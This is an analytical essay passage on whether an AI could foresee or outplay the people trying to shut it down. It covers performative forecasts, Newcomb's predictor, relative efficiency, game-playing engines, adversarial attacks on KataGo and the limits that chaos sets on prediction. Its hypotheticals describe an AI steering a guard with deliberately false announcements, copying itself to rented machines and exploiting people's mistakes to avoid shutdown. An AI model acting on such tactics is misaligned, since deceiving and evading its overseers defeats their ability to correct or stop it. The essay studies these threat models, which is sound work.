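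An AI that expects only one attempt to shut it down cannot use trial and error, so it has to know the reaction in advance. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know every equation, including the one for how far people believe the forecast, and may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. In Palacio-Vera's own model, some people, whom he calls hermits, do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. If there are enough hermits, and everyone revises their expectations after mistakes, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it.

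A forecaster may also have reasons not to announce the fixed point. Suppose that a candidate's chance of winning is 0.40 + 0.25p when the forecast is p, and that the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. This is a standard way to reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. Here the average penalty is 0.40 − 0.55p + 0.5p², which is smallest when the forecaster announces 55 percent, although the true chance will then be 53.75 percent. The penalty is smaller there because a forecast above the fixed point makes the outcome slightly more certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for events with two outcomes, a different penalty can bring the best announcement as close to a fixed point as desired,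 provided the forecast's influence is bounded. For events with more than two outcomes, this is impossible. In the paper's simulations of a simple case, the forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

There may also be several fixed points. If depositors expect a run on their bank, they withdraw their money and cause one, but if they expect calm, they leave their money there and no run happens. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do trackers. He finds that in a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the point to AI systems built only to predict. If investors act on such a system's forecasts, its prediction that a share price will fall could cause a sell-off that lowers the price. Both the high price and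 the low one might be fixed points, so a system that selected between them would be influencing the world, even though its forecast came true.

When there is only one fixed point, an AI that must announce correct forecasts can make only one, which may be that people will switch it off.

### Reactions that leave no fixed point

Scriven objected to Simon's result because voters' reactions may jump as the forecast changes. Suppose that 52 of 100 voters support a candidate, but five of them will desert him if the published forecast shows him winning. He gets 47 votes and loses if the pollster forecasts a win, but gets 52 and wins if the pollster forecasts a loss. His share of the vote drops from 52 to 47 percent as the forecast passes 50 percent, so no published forecast can match the result. If only one supporter would desert him, a forecast of 51 percent would come true. Scriven thought it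 highly plausible that such jumps sometimes occur.

When one person chooses between two acts, her response to a forecast can only jump from one act to the other. Suppose an AI forecasts whether she will cut the power, expressed as a percentage that can only be 0 or 100. If she always defies the forecast, a forecast of 0 produces 100 and a forecast of 100 produces 0, so neither is a fixed point. Announcing a probability does not help either, because she can make that wrong too. One voter in a large electorate barely changes the overall percentage, but here one person's decision is the entire result. Fixed points therefore help an AI much more in predicting crowds than in predicting the one person who controls a switch.

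Crowds can also make a correct public forecast impossible. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model with many markets and an uncertain future, such a forecast may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Scriven also noted that Simon's pollster succeeds by knowing how the voters would have voted without the forecast and how they will react to it, neither of which the voters know. A counterpredictive voter rich enough to repeat the poll could learn both and make an exact forecast wrong.

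Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise can always find predictions that pass demanding tests of calibration, even if a small change in the prediction abruptly changes how people react. The forecaster publishes predictions for many rounds and adjusts them after seeing each outcome. It uses an algorithm designed to stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. For every later forecast, it picks one of its earlier prediction rules at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

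This result is compatible with the example of the person who makes every announced probability wrong by at least 50 points, because the two use different standards. Suppose the AI announces 50 percent on half of all occasions and 51 percent on the other half, and she acts every time she hears 50 and never when she hears 51. The forecasts look accurate if they are grouped together as "about 50 percent", since she acted half the time, but both figures are badly wrong when checked separately. The algorithms that Perdomo uses as examples guarantee success on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and such tests cannot separate 50 from 51.

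Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what people do. The AI in the example announces almost the same number whether or not she is about to act, so randomising keeps its forecasts calibrated by giving up the information they were meant to provide.

Still, the AI knows which of the two numbers it announced. If it also knows her rule, it knows exactly what she will do.

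### Predicting the response to each action

Scriven considered the objection that a counterpredictive person is easy to predict because she always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. He replied that when there are many options, ruling out one still leaves many others. He also argued that a predictor who knows she is counterpredictive can't reach a well-founded prediction at all, unless she is badly mistaken about what he knows, so she has no such prediction to oppose. If he picks an option without good grounds, she may choose it anyway, because she knows he cannot be sure of it.

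Both answers are about a predictor who has to believe his own forecast, but an AI that wants to influence someone doesn't have to believe what it announces. Suppose a guard can either stay at his post or leave, and always does the opposite of whatever the AI announces. If the AI wants him to leave, it announces that he will stay. It can therefore control him as easily as it could a guard who obeys every order. The announcement is false, but the AI actually predicts that he will leave if it announces "stay" and stay if it announces "leave", and both of these conditional predictions are true.

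Scriven did not draw this conclusion, but Syrakos comes close to it. He notes that a demon outside his row of dominoes could choose which of two futures will happen if it were free to put the block in either slot. He also gives a short computer program that takes as input a prediction of its output, "true" or "false", and then prints the opposite. Nobody can enter a correct prediction, but anyone who has read the code and wants it to print "false" can enter "true".

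Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering, as distinct from learning, which means fitting a model to people's existing behaviour. If a video service predicts that you will like a film and therefore displays it prominently, its prediction becomes more likely to come true. They measure a company's capacity to steer by the largest average change it could cause in people's behaviour or in other data about them. A navigation service with millions of users can shift traffic, while a small competitor mostly has to adapt to existing traffic. An AI that could steer people would have less need to predict what they would have done without it.

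Steering becomes harder when people have more than two options. Suppose the guard values staying at 10, calling his supervisor at 8 and leaving at 6, and surprising the AI adds 5 to any of them. If the AI announces "stay", calling is worth 13 to him and leaving 11, so he calls. If it announces "call" or "leave", staying is worth 15, so he stays. The AI correctly predicts how he would respond to each announcement, but none would make him leave. Its best course is to avoid announcing "stay", since that would make him call.

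The guard might also realise that the AI is steering him. If he sees that it said "stay" because it wants him to leave, he can stay. The AI could have predicted this too, but only if it kept its conditional predictions secret from him. If he learns that it expects him to leave on hearing "stay", he can defy that forecast just as he could defy a simpler one. If he tries to work out the conditional predictions himself, the result depends, as in Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven, on whether he can finish the calculation in time.

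The AI must also learn what people would do after announcements it has never made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method for learning how outcomes depend on forecasts, which treats each past forecast as one more piece of data about a person. The method is reliable under certain conditions, for example if the forecaster varied its past forecasts at random. If the forecaster always gave similar people similar forecasts, the records may not show whether the forecast or the person's circumstances caused the outcome. An AI that experimented on people to get better data would also show them how it works.

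Perfect conditional predictions do not guarantee success. The AI that can run in only one place may know exactly how people would respond to either choice of machines and still fail whichever it chooses. The assumption that it foresees every response is now consistent, but no longer implies that the AI wins.

### Newcomb's predictor

Decision theorists usually assume that Newcomb's Being exists. Many give it an accuracy such as 99 percent, which is enough to make the puzzle work and avoids arguments about infallibility. But a perfect Being isn't contradictory. Suppose the choosers are computer programs that have no random element and never receive the forecast. Before filling the boxes, the Being runs a copy of each program on the same information the original will have. The copy makes the same choice the original will make, so the Being is always right. Anyone who thinks a perfect Being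 is impossible therefore has to explain why people could not be predicted in the same way.

One objection is that if the Being cannot be wrong, you are not free to choose anything other than what it predicted. But the Being's infallibility means only that its forecast and your choice must match. That does not imply you had to make that choice, because if you had chosen differently, the Being would have predicted differently. People who think a free choice must be open until the moment it is made, whatever the state of the world beforehand, will reject this reply and conclude that no perfect predictor of free choices can exist, however it works.

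The forecast and your choice can have the same earlier cause, so the reply doesn't require your choice to affect the past. In the example of the programs, the code determines what the copy does and later what the original does.

Another objection is that a perfect Being would make the payoffs contradictory, but the two claims behind it can both be true. One is that you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the second box contains, because its contents are already fixed. The other is that everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000, while everyone who takes only the second box gets $1 million. The first claim is about what you could get from the boxes as they now stand, and the other is about people who found different contents. People who take both boxes and people who take one disagree about which comparison should guide the choice, but that disagreement does not make the Being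 impossible.

A chooser who wants to defy the forecast causes more trouble, but only if she can learn what it is. Suppose the second box were made of glass. If she takes both boxes when it is full and only the second when it is empty, the Being is wrong every time. When the second box is empty, she gives up $1,000 and goes home with nothing. Someone who cares only about money would take both boxes either way, so a forecast of "both" would come true. In Newcomb's version the second box is closed, so a chooser willing to give up money to prove the Being wrong can't use this strategy unless she can work out the forecast in some other way.

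Fredericks's objection about light signals excludes only certainty, and a sealed room would block the light.

These replies show that Newcomb's Being is consistent, but they depend on the puzzle's rules. The chooser cannot see into the second box, and the Being leaves that box empty if it predicts that she will let a random event decide, so it doesn't have to predict the event itself. A storyteller can stipulate a perfect predictor of people trying to shut down an AI, but those people may be able to see what the AI is doing, and no rule penalizes them for deciding by coin toss.

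## The view that an AI could win without foreseeing every response

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the people most worried about superintelligence, but they do not assume that it would foresee everything. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page of the book's online supplement, states that "more advanced" does not mean "omniscient". They claim that a superintelligence would beat people anyway, much as a strong chess program beats an amateur without having predicted the amateur's moves. If they are right, a story in which a superintelligence wins does not need a perfect predictor, and so it avoids the problem of people who learn of a forecast and defy it.

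### Errors that nobody can spot in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares replace omniscience with a property they call relative efficiency. An agent that is efficient relative to you may still make mistakes, but you can't identify them in advance. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI safety, divides the property into those two kinds.

Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. Suppose aliens with thousands of years more science than ours estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be wrong, but you have no reason to expect it to be 10 percent too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is. They can think of anything you can. Let a be the agent's estimate, x the true value and K everything you know. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if the expected value of a − x, given K, is zero. Its errors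 can be large, as long as you can't predict their direction.

How accurate such an agent has to be depends on how much you know. If you know only that three in ten guards refuse a certain order, an AI that estimates a 30 percent chance of refusal for each guard is efficient relative to you.

An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If you can see that plan Y would produce more paperclips than plan X, you should expect the AI not to follow X. If it does follow X, Y probably has a flaw that you missed, or X is better than it looked.

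When Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad, most people check what they have overlooked. This reaction makes sense only when the gap in skill is large. Someone moderately better than you will usually beat you, but will also make blunders that you correctly recognise.

Relative efficiency rules out many stories in which people outwit an AI, because those stories depend on the AI missing something that its opponents, or even the audience, can see. An AI can be efficient in this sense without knowing what people will do.

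Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as a real example. An uncle who likes Super Mario might buy Nintendo shares at $14.81, but the people selling them have heard of Super Mario too. If a single hedge fund had discovered the game before anyone else, it would have kept buying shares until the price reflected the discovery. Traders who profit from a pricing mistake help correct it, so very few people can forecast tomorrow's price better than the market, even though the market is often wrong. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's friends were exceptions, and made money by foreseeing how the Covid lockdowns would affect share prices.

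The market is a better model for beliefs than for actions. Arbital points out that nobody has found a way to make a market design a nuclear power plant, and that companies persist for years in mistakes that many investors recognise, because the investors can't make money by correcting them. Prices become efficient through competition between traders, and a single AI has no traders to correct it.

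A reader of the Arbital article offered a different reason to expect efficiency from a superintelligence. The reader assumed that it corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict one of those errors, it could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but the second assumption is close to the conclusion itself. A program can be superhuman at a task and still fail to recognise a mistake that people see easily, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

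Efficiency relative to everyone, on every subject, would raise the same difficulties as perfect prediction. A guard who has privately decided to leave his post at noon knows something the AI may not. If he learns that the AI gives him only a 30 percent chance of leaving, he can say in advance that the figure is too low. A company's directors can likewise sometimes use confidential information to predict a change in its share price. The claim is much safer when it covers only information that both sides have, but it then leaves out people's private intentions. Arbital also suggests picturing an efficient agent as a time machine that always produces the output leading to the most paperclips. Such a machine would have to be right about how people would react to every possible output, so the picture assumes far more than the definition does.

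### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how an amateur can foresee Stockfish's victory without foreseeing its moves. Its example is Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably found something good that you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably bad. Knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it therefore helps you predict the result, even though you can't predict its next move any better than RandomBlue's.

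Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that people cannot consistently predict what a superintelligence will do. Someone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions herself, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. That is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Arbital makes an exception for very simple domains, where people may already know the best move.

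The proof is about a weaker mind predicting a stronger one, so it gives no reason to think that the stronger mind can predict the weaker one.

### Plans that wait for the other side to move

In some games a player can be certain of winning without predicting anything. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player takes one counter, leaving 20. Whenever the opponent then takes k counters, the first player takes 4 − k, which leaves 16 counters, then 12, 8, 4 and none.

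The first player is following a contingency plan, which states a reply to each possible response. The opponent has three choices on each of five turns, so there are 243 ways to play against the plan, and all of them lose. The first player doesn't need to forecast the opponent's moves, because they see each one before having to answer it. But the plan works only if the rules limit what the opponent can do and there is an effective reply to every permitted move. The AI that can still switch machines after people have acted has such a plan too.

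Even a perfect plan needs a good enough starting position. If the pile has 20 counters when the AI moves first, an opponent who knows the trick will win every time, however intelligent the AI is. In tic-tac-toe neither side can force a win, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

From a losing position, the AI needs its opponent to make a mistake. Suppose the pile has 20 counters and the opponent chooses moves at random. If the AI takes one counter at a time, the opponent wins only by finding the one correct reply five times in a row, which has a chance of (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. After any mistake, the AI can follow the winning plan itself. An opponent who knew the plan would win every game, but the AI beats the random opponent more than 99 percent of the time without predicting any of its moves.

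Strong chess players sometimes deliberately start in a losing position by giving up a piece to make the game more equal. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Carlsen would probably beat you without one of his rooks, unless you are a chess master, and they measure a player's superiority by the size of the handicap the player can overcome. They cite no match results for this illustration. A player who starts a rook down can't win against good enough replies, so they have to set problems that the opponent is likely to get wrong. Knowing how people make mistakes therefore helps more than it would in an even game. An AI that starts with no money or machines of its own, in a building where other people control the power, might be in a similar position.

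Nobody can work out a complete plan for a game the size of Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Programs wait for the opponent's move and then search for a good reply. If a reply is strong enough to beat the opponent's best continuation, it also beats the weaker ones, so the program doesn't need to predict which one a person would choose. But the program searches only a tiny part of the game, so its reply isn't guaranteed to be that strong.

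### How much efficiency the arguments need

A commenter on Arbital's article doubted that relative efficiency matters much to arguments about AI risk, having seen very few that rest on epistemic efficiency. Most are about systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and the commenter saw no sudden change in the safety problem, or in AI's economic value, at the point where a system becomes smarter in every way. Efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects people discuss, but hardly any require it. The commenter also thought that assuming an AI smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to start from an AI that is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

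A participant in the same discussion defended efficiency as "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", and as a useful answer to people who say an AI will do something foolish when they can already see a better option. But the participant conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

In the shutdown story, an AI that copies itself to rented machines before anyone notices only has to be better than its operators at a few things for a few hours. It could succeed despite making mistakes that they would find in a month of study. It would be less certain to succeed than an AI that could foresee every response, and anyone telling the story would have to explain how it got the access and the time.

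### Strong chess programs predict people badly

If winning at chess depended on predicting the opponent, the best programs would be good at predicting human moves. McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They sorted the games into nine bands by the players' ratings, took 10,000 games from each band, and checked how often each program chose the move the human had made. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions in each band.

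Stockfish, then the computer world champion, chose the same move as the human player between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, did so at most 46 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a similar network, Maia, on human games. It reached about 53 percent, although it would have no chance against either of the other two.

Once a chess program was already strong, making it stronger did little to improve its predictions of human moves. Versions of Stockfish that searched 11, 13 and 15 moves deep differed considerably in strength but matched human moves almost equally often. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse, by 5 to 10 percentage points, because a program that searches ahead finds out why a tempting move fails, whereas the person may play it. To predict a person, a program has to identify which bad moves look good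 to someone of that person's ability, but it can win without doing this if it finds good moves.

Playing chess well and predicting human moves are overlapping skills, because people often find the best move. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared several programs on positions from medium-length online games, with the players divided into three groups by rating. The weakest version of Leela matched only 26 percent of human moves even in the rating group that suited it best, far fewer than the strongest version did.

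| Program | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia, trained on mid-rated players | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The programs built to win are worst at predicting the moves of weaker players, even though they would beat those players most easily. They predict masters most accurately, because masters play more of the moves that the programs rate highest.

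Predictions have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1 percent of human moves on a different set of 884,049 positions, where Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent. The same network design, trained on games between engines, added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of the time. The design therefore produced a better predictor or a better player, depending on whether it was trained on human or engine games.

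The Maia programs were given the board and the players' ratings but not the time left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the clock. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which leave out positions reached after a player has run short of time, their model predicted 57.88 percent of human moves, only slightly more than Maia-3's 57.46 percent. On a wider set of games the gap grew to 56.79 against 55.45 percent, and when players had less than a twentieth of their time left, it was nearly five percentage points. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers swapped the clock data between positions, which shows that it did come from the clock. They also trained two smaller models that differed mainly in whether they had this information. In positions where people were desperately short of time, 11.6 percent of human moves were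 blunders, compared with 11.4 percent for the model with the clock and 9.5 percent for the model without it, which therefore underestimated how often people would blunder under time pressure.

Predicting a particular player takes more data. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting Maia to an individual gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000 games, the unadjusted program often did better. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs far fewer games because it starts from profiles of other players and adapts them. According to *Matilda*, about 20 games can be enough.

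Even a program that predicts 57 percent of moves would predict ten in a row only about 0.4 percent of the time, if each prediction had the same independent chance of being right. Stockfish predicts human moves less accurately than that, yet it beats every human player. Chess therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares over the storyteller who says that the AI must have seen everything coming. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would be bad at predicting people, since it could learn that skill separately.

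### Poker, where the other side's cards are hidden

A chess player can wait and see what the opponent does, but a poker player has to act without seeing the opponent's cards. If a player bets every good hand and never bets a bad one, opponents soon learn to tell which hands are good. The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among options at random with set probabilities.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a program is equally likely to have a winning hand or a losing one. Which hand it has is revealed to the program but not to the opponent. The program can bet 100 chips. The opponent then either folds, giving up the pot, or calls, matching the bet so that the better hand takes everything. If the program doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. Suppose the program bets with every winning hand and a random half of its losing hands. It then bets three-quarters of the time.

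If the opponent always folds, the program wins the 100 chips in the pot whenever it bets, so it gains 0.75 × 100 = 75 chips on average. If the opponent always calls, the program gains 200 chips with its winning hands and loses 100 with its bluffs, so it averages 0.5 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = 75. Any mixture of folding and calling also gives 75. The program doesn't need to predict which the opponent will choose, and revealing its strategy wouldn't lower its average gain.

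A correct forecast would still be useful. Against an opponent who always folds, the program could bet every hand and gain 100 chips on average. But if the forecast were wrong and the opponent always called, betting every hand would gain only 50. The mixed strategy gives up some possible profit so that its result doesn't depend on predicting the opponent correctly.

Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy, because when both players use one, neither can do better by changing only their own play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, mainly by approximating an equilibrium rather than by studying its opponents' habits. The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, although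 a related program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

An AI trying to avoid a shutdown would benefit from this kind of strategy only if the minimum result were good enough. If it can run in only one of two places and has to choose first, choosing at random gives it a 50 percent chance of avoiding shutdown when people have to guess where it is. If they can see where it went before they act, randomising doesn't help.

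### Go programs that lost to weaker players

A program that improves by playing against itself should, under idealised conditions, eventually reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a real program can fall far short of this. They trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though its training used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

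The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Letting KataGo search longer reduced the problem, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman Go programs.

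The adversary beat KataGo by predicting its moves. When a program trained by self-play searches ahead, it assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does, but the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo also learned to predict opponents' moves during training, but only to speed up its learning, and it didn't use those predictions when it played. It didn't need them to beat human professionals, but its general strength wasn't enough against an opponent trained against it.

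These games are also evidence against calling superhuman game programs efficient relative to everyone. Experts who know the trick can say in advance which kind of position KataGo will misjudge, and more computation doesn't correct the mistake. Arbital had described chess programs as efficient relative to ordinary players but not relative to grandmasters with hours to think. The Go results go further, because KataGo's mistakes were obvious even to amateurs.

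Later attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions that contained the ring trick to the program's training. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. But a new adversary with a larger ring won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at a lower search setting, using a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

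The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games at the highest search setting. A newly trained adversary won 81 percent at a lower setting, and its training used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The researchers then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type to test whether the original design had caused the weakness, but the new program was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

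The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more positions. But each time it learned to handle the examples it had seen, variations that a person would barely notice still defeated it. A superintelligence might generalise better and might look for such weaknesses in itself, but its skill in ordinary encounters would not prove that it had found them all.

People facing an AI would have to find a weakness before they could exploit it. The adversaries practised against an exact copy of KataGo, could check what it would do in any position, and lost nothing when an attempt failed. A laboratory might have similar access to its own AI before releasing it, but someone trying to shut down an escaped AI probably wouldn't. Practising against a similar system might help, since the original trick also worked on Go programs that the adversary had never played.

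An AI could use the same method against people. It would not need to be better than them at everything if it could practise on accurate models of them and find a mistake they reliably make.

### What games leave out

A Go program can list every move its opponent is allowed to make, but an AI and the people trying to stop it have no such list of each other's options. In Arbital's example, a tic-tac-toe program that can only draw under the rules turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A superintelligence might find options that people wouldn't recognise as dangerous even if they saw them, just as someone in the eleventh century could not have told from a drawing that an air conditioner would cool a house. People can also act outside the rules. They might cut the power to a chess program that is about to win, or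 ask another AI for help. An AI's contingency plans cover only the responses it has considered. It has to improvise against any others, and whether it can depends on how much time it has and what it controls.

Real conflicts also involve resources that the other side doesn't know about. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they know what is in the deck. In a real conflict, the AI may not know that the building has a second power switch, and people may not know that the AI has rented more machines. Even one hidden counter can ruin a perfect plan in the game with 21 counters. Suppose the AI leaves four, which should win. If the opponent secretly adds a counter and then takes one, the AI has to move with four left and loses to correct play.

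The rules of a game also require both sides to take part. A chess player who walks away simply loses, but refusing to take part often has more effect outside a game. A guard who won't read the AI's messages can't be persuaded by them, however well it understands him. People can also refuse to connect an AI to the internet, or to build it at all, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. But refusal works only while the AI still needs something from the people who refuse. Once it is running on rented machines, a guard in the laboratory gains little by ignoring it, and it may find someone else willing to help.

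## The view that the world is too irregular to be foreseen

Even if nobody learns what an AI has forecast or tries to prove it wrong, the AI may still fail to foresee what people will do, because events can depend on details too small for anyone to measure. People who make this objection can accept that perfect prediction is logically consistent. They think predictability ends sooner than the thought experiment requires, and some add that humans already forecast about as well as anyone could.

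### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Its rules may still be simple and exact. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.300, you get 0.600, 0.200, 0.400 and 0.800. Starting from 0.301, you get 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. The gap doubles at every step until it reaches 0.128 at the seventh. At the eighth, the first sequence is at 0.800, while the second has passed 1 and dropped back to 0.056. Someone who measured the starting number to within 0.001 could know the rule, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still be wrong by about three quarters of the range after eight steps.

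Let e₀ be the initial error and suppose it grows as e₀ × exp(λt), where t is time and λ measures how fast errors grow. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than a baseline guess. The error reaches Δ at the prediction horizon, T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/e₀). The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

Better measurement helps very little because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the doubling game, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerable error of 0.25 give a horizon of about 8 steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it to 18 steps, and a million times more precisely to 28. More intelligence doesn't remove the initial error. Heninger and Johnson list many possible sources of it, including imprecise instruments, theories untested in the conditions at hand, rounding in the calculation, outside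 forces the forecaster left out, and the random motion of atoms.

Their main example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days and have steadily improved, but after about ten days they predict worse than a guess based on the local climate. The true limit may be stricter than the formula's, which allows a forecast of any length if the initial error is small enough. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the climate physicist Palmer (2024) explains that the equations of fluid motion seem to allow no forecast beyond a fixed time, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller disturbances grow faster, because each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added four days, two days, one day and so on, halving each time, the total would never exceed eight days.

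Other chaotic systems allow longer forecasts. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables, and the best machine-learning models stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows about 26 billion times over that period, so the starting data would normally need to be accurate to at least ten digits. A simulated system can supply such data, but nobody can measure the atmosphere that well. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports a study by Selz and Craig, who found that machine-learning weather models fail to reproduce the growth of tiny fluctuations. An AI that relied on such a model could overestimate how far ahead it could predict.

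### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) worked out a prediction horizon for pinball in an article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He simplified the game to three round bumpers at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball moves at a constant speed without friction, and the player wants it to keep bouncing between the bumpers.

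Suppose the ball arrives at a bumper a tiny distance d to one side of where the forecaster expected. Because the bumper is curved, the ball strikes it at an angle that differs from the predicted one by at least d/R. The ball leaves at the same angle as it arrived, so its new path is off by twice that difference. After crossing the gap to the next bumper, it is at least 2L × d/R away from the predicted path. With these measurements, 2L/R = 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

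An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that should have hit the next bumper in the centre could miss it. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate would add only about nine bounces.

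Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom without making its velocity too uncertain. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Under the principle, the position of an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second can be known to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a distance ten million times smaller than an atom. Atom-sized irregularities in the ball and the bumpers are a more plausible obstacle. Still, the correction makes little difference to the forecast, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

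A reader of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* on LessWrong objected that the behaviour of an idealised ball, in a game with no player, shows nothing about the limits of skill, and asked whether a result of 13 bounces would have proved that there was no limit. Heninger describes how professionals reduce the ball's time in the chaotic part of the board. They catch it on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He thinks chaos still limits how well anyone can play. His calculation doesn't show where that limit is, because a player who seldom needs to predict 12 bounces can keep improving in other ways.

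### From pinball to brains and societies

Heninger could calculate a horizon for pinball because its equations are known and simple, but nobody has such equations for a person. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), he reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. Recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity look unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or noise, except in cases such as epileptic seizures. Where neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Heninger infers that, in whatever respects a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original after about a second.

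The copy might stay accurate somewhat longer, because the horizon also depends on how precise the copy is. If the Lyapunov time were half a second and errors had to grow a millionfold before they mattered, the copy would remain accurate for about seven seconds, which is still far too short for planning a week of conversations with a guard.

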